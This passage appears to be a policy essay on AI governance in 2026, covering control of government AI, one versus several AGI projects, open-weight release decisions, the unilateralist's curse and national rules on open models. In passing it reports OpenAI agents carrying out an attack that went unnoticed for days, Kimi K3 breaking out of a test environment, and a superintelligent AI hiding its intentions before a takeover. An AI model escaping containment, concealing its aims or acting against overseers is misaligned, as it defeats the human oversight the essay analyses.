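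Public institutions can limit a company's power without copying its technology. Ma reports that Amodei pointed to the courts and supported a body like FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers. But courts depend on officials to carry out their rulings. If AI systems replace those officials and obey the ruler, a judge can declare a coup illegal but not stop it. Legislators therefore need to decide whom government AI systems must obey before those systems replace the people who could refuse orders.

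Oversight must also cover what developers do in private. The July open letter supporting open weights, which 235 companies signed, warned that closed models can be "breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers keep safeguards on the AI their own staff use, so that even the chief executive cannot secretly direct it. A company could require two people to approve any use without safeguards and let outside evaluators read the records. These rules would be useful even if every developer kept its weights private. However, OpenAI did not notice its agents' attack for days, which suggests that internal monitoring needs to improve a great deal first.

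### One project or several

Some people would accept more concentrated power to reduce the other dangers. They would merge the leading Western developers into one AGI project, perhaps under the American government. With no Western rival to race, the project could slow down as it got close to AGI, and the government could help protect its model weights. A merger would also reduce the number of teams that might build an uncontrollable AI by mistake, which matters most if one such AI would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

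Having many powerful AI developers would also be dangerous, even if every AI obeyed its owner. If several countries had AI-run armies, one that required an officer to approve each response might lose to one that let its AI respond in seconds, so each country would gradually remove its officers from the decision. Companies might do the same with managers who slow them down. People could end up with very little control without anyone having chosen to give it up, a process researchers call *gradual disempowerment*. The armies might also go to war. A single authority could forbid these practices, whereas competing powers would have to agree to a ban and trust one another to comply.

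Merging the Western companies would not solve this if China kept its own project. Forethought thinks China might respond by merging its developers too and trying harder to steal the American weights. A Western merger might also make a late slowdown less likely if its supporters had justified it as a way to beat China. One project for the whole world would avoid that rivalry. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively favours one, although its author describes the note as unfinished. But no equally strong outsider could restrain such a project, so its rules would have to work the first time.

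Forethought tentatively prefers several Western AI projects to one. It considers the question very uncertain and says that nobody should be confident that merging the projects would be good.

| Question | To favour one project, assume that | To favour several, assume that |
|---|---|---|
| Racing in the West | Regulators could not stop rivals from cutting corners | Regulators could, and rivals would also compete to look safe |
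| Racing with China | China would speed up less than the merged project | China would speed up about as much |
| Theft of weights | Governments could not protect several companies | They could, or one project would attract much stronger attacks |
| Abuse of power | Checks would still bind a project stronger than everyone else | Its leaders could ignore them |

Forethought suggests that a single project could be made less dangerous by limiting it to training the basic models and testing their safety, while private companies adapt the models and sell access to them. The project then couldn't charge monopoly prices or use its AI for political lobbying. Forethought still prefers real competitors, because a project's leaders can abandon a policy more easily than a company can ignore its rivals.

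The choice also depends on how likely each catastrophe seems. Forethought's assessment puts the risk of doom from misaligned AI below 10%. Suppose the chance of losing control is 8% with several projects, and merging them halves it. Merging lowers that risk by four percentage points, so it is a mistake if it raises the chance of a permanent dictatorship by more than four points, assuming the two outcomes are equally bad. Someone who puts the initial chance of losing control at 50% would expect merging to lower it by 25 points, and might reasonably accept a much greater danger of dictatorship in exchange.

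## Releases that cannot be withdrawn, and who should decide on them

Nobody can undo the release of a model's weights, whereas a government that merges its AI developers into one project can split them up again later, at least while the project still obeys the law. Companies that campaign for open models conceded in Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (July 2026) that developers cannot control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

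A developer that keeps its weights private can still publish them next year, so if waiting was a mistake, people lose some months of benefits. But the harm from a mistaken release may continue for as long as anyone has a copy of the weights.

### When waiting is worth it

Waiting helps only if someone uses the time to find out whether the model is safe or to prepare for its release. Suppose a model would bring 10 units of benefit a month for the next two years, until better models replaced it. Its developer thinks there is a 5% chance that releasing it would also lead to a disaster that does 2,000 units of harm. Releasing it today would bring an average net benefit of 240 − 100 = 140 units.

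The developer could instead spend three months on tests that would reveal the danger four times out of five. The delay would lose 30 units of benefit, but the tests would cut the chance of a disaster from 5% to 1%, so testing first is worth about 182 units on average. If the tests could reveal nothing, the delay would reduce the value to 110 units. With these invented numbers, the tests justify a three-month delay if they would catch a little over a third of such dangers.

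While a release is delayed, defenders lack a model they can run privately, which Hugging Face needed in July 2026. A delay also achieves little if another developer releases a similar model in the meantime. Because a developer can always think of one more test, it should decide beforehand which results would be good enough to justify release.

A seizure of power could also be irreversible, but releasing model weights would probably do little to prevent one, so this risk only partly offsets the case for waiting.

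The power to withdraw a model can also hurt people who have done nothing wrong. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one living in the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers worldwide. Nobody could have switched off a model that people had already downloaded. This is a good reason for businesses to want open weights, and also for care in choosing which weights to release.

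### The unilateralist's curse

A careful developer may wait and then see a less careful one release a similar model. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) studied situations in which any one of several people can take a step that affects everyone. Even if all of these people want only what is best for everyone, somebody will take the step more often than is best if each acts on their own judgment. Bostrom and his co-authors call this the *unilateralist's curse*.

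Imagine that *n* developers have similar models, all too dangerous to release, and that each developer has a probability *p* of wrongly judging its model safe. If they judge independently, the probability that all of them hold back is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability that at least one releases is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each developer independently has a 5% chance of releasing a system, the chance that at least one does is about 40% with ten developers and about 92% with fifty. None of them has to be as reckless as Alexander's Dr. Amoral, because the decision falls to whoever underestimates the danger most. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, compared this to an auction, where the winner may have overpaid because everyone else thought the item was worth less.

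The 40% figure applies if the developers' mistakes are independent. If all ten rely on the same safety test and it wrongly passes the model, they all make the same mistake, and the chance of a release is only 5%. Real developers probably fall in between. If there is a 2.5% chance that shared evidence misleads all ten, and independent mistakes account for the rest of each developer's 5%, the chance of at least one release is about 25%.

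Agreement among developers is also less reassuring when they rely on the same evidence. If ten developers call a model safe because of one test, their agreement counts as only one judgment.

Copying makes a first release less likely but its consequences worse. If five of the ten developers only follow the others, only five decide independently, and the chance of a first release falls to 23%. But after a first release, the followers may release several more models, each of which seems to add little risk because a similar one is already available.

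Bostrom and his co-authors recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should not act on their own judgment alone. A developer that sees nine careful rivals holding back similar models has reason to suspect that it has missed something. This reasoning works only if the rivals held back because of the danger, rather than to protect their sales.

Giving everyone a veto creates the opposite problem. Suppose a model would do far more good than harm, but its developer needs the consent of ten regulators, each with a 5% chance of wrongly judging it dangerous. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one blocks it is again about 40%.

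A majority vote makes both mistakes less likely. If nine evaluators each had a 5% chance of being wrong and judged independently, five or more would be wrong only about three times in 100,000. Real evaluators use similar tests and would share some mistakes, so the majority would be wrong much more often than that. A vote works only if every developer accepts the result.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that the historical record does not support the principle, and notes that Bostrom and his co-authors concede this. Many people who defied a consensus, such as dissident scientists, turned out to be right. This is a good objection to applying the principle to every bold idea, but a weaker one where a mistake could be catastrophic, because people can look back only on the mistakes that humanity survived.

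### Waiting for a small disaster

Scott Alexander expects open-weight models to do enough harm that governments will eventually ban them, but he opposes campaigning for a ban now. On Astral Codex Ten in August 2026, he argued that people resent even small sacrifices to prepare for a disaster, then demand drastic action after the first shock. His examples are the attacks of 11 September 2001, Covid and the Hugging Face incident. He concludes that campaigners should demand early action only when acting after the first shock would be too late.

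A takeover by superintelligent AI meets that condition, because such an AI would hide its intentions until it was ready. Alexander thinks hacking with open-weight models does not meet it, because he expects criminals to do billions of dollars of damage, and everyone to panic and ban open weights in response, long before the internet collapses. He thinks the same of biological attacks, though they worry him more.

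Alexander's other reason is political. Supporters of open weights are powerful and sure they are right, so people worried about superintelligence would use up their influence fighting them and still lose. He also thinks the supporters have a point, because open weights are one of the easier ways for people to have AI that truly belongs to them. He would be shocked if the supporters avoided even a small disaster, but thinks they deserve the chance to try.

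Much of Alexander's case for waiting is advice to campaigners with limited influence. It gives less reason to wait to a government that could require safety tests at modest cost, and Alexander supports otherwise good policies that happen to restrict open weights. His case also depends on limited harm coming first and on governments then reacting strongly enough.

With hacking, limited harm has come before any catastrophe. In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. They also report that Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute, though it did not try to attack other companies' websites.

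The reaction has been milder than Alexander predicted. Moonshot and Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of new models, and Alibaba kept the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model private. Ding and Anderson link these restrictions to pressure from the Chinese government, which had proposed to ban exports of AI hacking tools. No panic followed the attacks in 14 countries, perhaps because they did too little damage. If so, Alexander could still be right about a larger attack.

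Biological attacks are a harder test because they are rare. Alexander counts on a small attack to serve as a warning. That attack would have to come while AI raised attackers' effectiveness from twice to 1,000 times its present level, which is about nine doublings. The table shows the chance of at least one attempted attack in that interval, assuming attempts occur at random and at a steady rate.

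| Average frequency of attempts | Effectiveness doubles every month | Effectiveness doubles every four months |
|---|---|---|
| One every five years | 14% | 45% |
| One a year | 53% | 95% |

Nobody knows which of these cases is closest to the truth. The warning is reliable only if attempts are fairly frequent, as Alexander expects them to become, and AI improves fairly slowly. An attack would also have to succeed well enough for people to notice it, and investigators would have to discover that a model had helped. They might miss the model's role, since an attack that kills two people instead of one does not look unusual, and an attacker with a private copy leaves no record with the developer.

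### The open letter of July 2026

Alexander was responding partly to the open letter in support of open weights. Like him, its signatories wanted restrictions to wait for evidence, and they called for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". But he expects such harms to occur, whereas they expect openness to make AI safer. They argued that many researchers could find flaws and develop safeguards, that defenders need models comparable to the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure".

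In his statement for Anthropic, Dario Amodei agreed with much of the letter, including its points about competition and customers' control over their own AI. He disputed its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely, and gave the example of biology, where an attack might be quick to prepare while a defence would take years.

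He also opposed a ban on American businesses using Chinese open-weight models, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be planning attacks. The mandatory safety tests he preferred would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities.

Neither side wants a general ban, so they are closer than their public quarrel suggests. They disagree about who has to produce evidence, and when. The signatories would leave open models alone until someone shows that they cause harm. Amodei would require every developer of a highly capable model to test it before release. Testing first makes more sense when a release cannot be recalled, provided that the tests measure what an attacker could do with an altered copy and do not take years.

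Critics suspected Anthropic of protecting its business. According to The Next Web, one wrote that open weights compete with the company's "corporate economic strategy", and Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese open-model company 01.AI, found those who had not signed far more interesting than those who had. The law firm Mishcon de Reya considered Anthropic's fears about cyberattacks credible, but warned that restrictions might favour large AI companies without stopping sophisticated attackers. It recommended, much as Amodei did, that regulators look at a model's capabilities and the controls they can enforce, not at openness alone.

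The signatories had commercial interests too. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) pointed out that Nvidia sells more chips when more people run their own models. OpenAI and Anthropic, meanwhile, make money by selling access to models that only they hold. Since both sides' arguments suit their business, their motives don't help much in judging who is right.

OpenAI's position was less predictable. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported on 22 July that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI signed the letter within days, though reports differ on when. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* lists it among the companies that did not sign, but quotes Altman as saying he was "glad to see" the support.

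OpenAI was not an original signatory of the letter. The launch version of Friday 24 July, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has 25 signatories, and OpenAI is not among them. The letter's web page now lists OpenAI but gives no signing dates. TechRadar reported on 25 July that OpenAI had signed, and Axios wrote that it joined over the weekend, so it probably signed on the Saturday or late on the Friday.

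Signing the letter does not necessarily contradict the company's warnings. The letter opposes "premature" restrictions without defining the term, so a company could sincerely sign it and still want controls on future models.

### The rules on open models

Governments have taken very different approaches, and several of their measures are still proposals or voluntary.

| Measure | Treatment of open-weight models | Status |
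|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Lighter duties, unless the model poses systemic risk | Law |
| US tests before release | Reportedly exempt | Voluntary and unpublished |
| US disclosure of Chinese models | Companies would have to announce that they use them | Under discussion |
| Chinese export controls | Licences for the most capable, with fast clearance promised for open releases | Draft, with temporary registration in force |

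The European Union's AI Act spares developers of free and open-source general-purpose models some duties, such as preparing technical documentation for regulators. The exemption does not apply if the model poses "systemic risk", meaning its capabilities could cause harm on a very large scale. The law presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer of such a model, whether its weights are public or private, must test it, reduce the risks, secure it against theft and tampering, and report serious incidents.

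A threshold based on the number of calculations used in training can miss a capable model that needed relatively few. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 is well above the threshold but that the open-weight Kimi K2.5, which scored almost as well, is below it. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it considers the model capable enough. It can also ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but a developer that has published the weights can only take down its own copy. The law's useful requirements for open models are therefore the ones that developers must meet before release.

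American officials have taken the opposite approach. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary programme in which developers give the government access to certain models up to 30 days before release. Officials described the details to AI companies in a private meeting on 4 August. Xinhua, China's state news agency (2026), reported in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* that officials asked only for closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, also reported an exemption for open models.

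Reports differ on how far the exemption goes. Xinhua says it covers American open-weight models, while The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that it covers Chinese ones. Both may be right, since a programme limited to closed American models would exempt all open models. These accounts come from unnamed people, and the White House does not plan to publish the framework. Xinhua adds that open-weight models might face review later if their capabilities jump.

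This seems backwards if the concern is irreversibility, because the government tests models that developers could still withdraw but exempts open models, which nobody can withdraw. The policy is partly defensible because open models have usually trailed closed ones by some months, so tests of closed models give warning of what open ones will soon do. The United States also cannot make Chinese developers submit their models. But it could still test American open models before release and Chinese ones as soon as the weights appear.

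The Treasury and the White House science office have discussed making American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI, according to Hindustan Times. The rule would affect companies such as Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. Officials want to discourage dependence on China without a ban, and it was unclear whether the idea was gaining support. Disclosure might embarrass some businesses, but it would do almost nothing to prevent catastrophic misuse, because a terrorist would not comply.

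China published draft export controls on 16 October 2026. They would ban the export of six AI technologies and require licences for another 17, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). The banned technologies include tools that generate malicious code able to attack essential services or government systems, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

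China's proposed export controls would require developers to get a licence before exporting the core technology of some large models, including their weights. A model would qualify if it used at least 10²⁶ calculations in training, had at least two trillion parameters, or ranked in the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards (Shivam, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, 2026). Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, meets the size condition. But the rules would not cover technology already released as open source, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026).

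AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that China's draft export controls would also exempt hosted access through an API. The United States took the opposite approach in June, when it treated access to Anthropic's hosted models as an export. China's draft better reflects the fact that a developer can cut off a hosted service later but cannot recall weights.

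The effect on future open models depends on how officials handle licences. A spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce promised that open-source releases would be cleared immediately on filing, but Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, said it was unclear what this would mean in practice. If clearance is automatic, the licence will not stop a dangerous release. If officials examine each model, they will be able to block many of the world's strongest open-weight models, and they will presumably use that power to protect China's interests, which only partly coincide with everyone's safety.

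The consultation ended on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer still described the controls as a proposal on 3 December. But one part has been in force since 16 October. Chinese companies must register with the ministry before they license the listed technologies, including model weights, for use abroad. They must also register exports that were already under way on that date. Akin notes that the exact scope of this duty is still unsettled.
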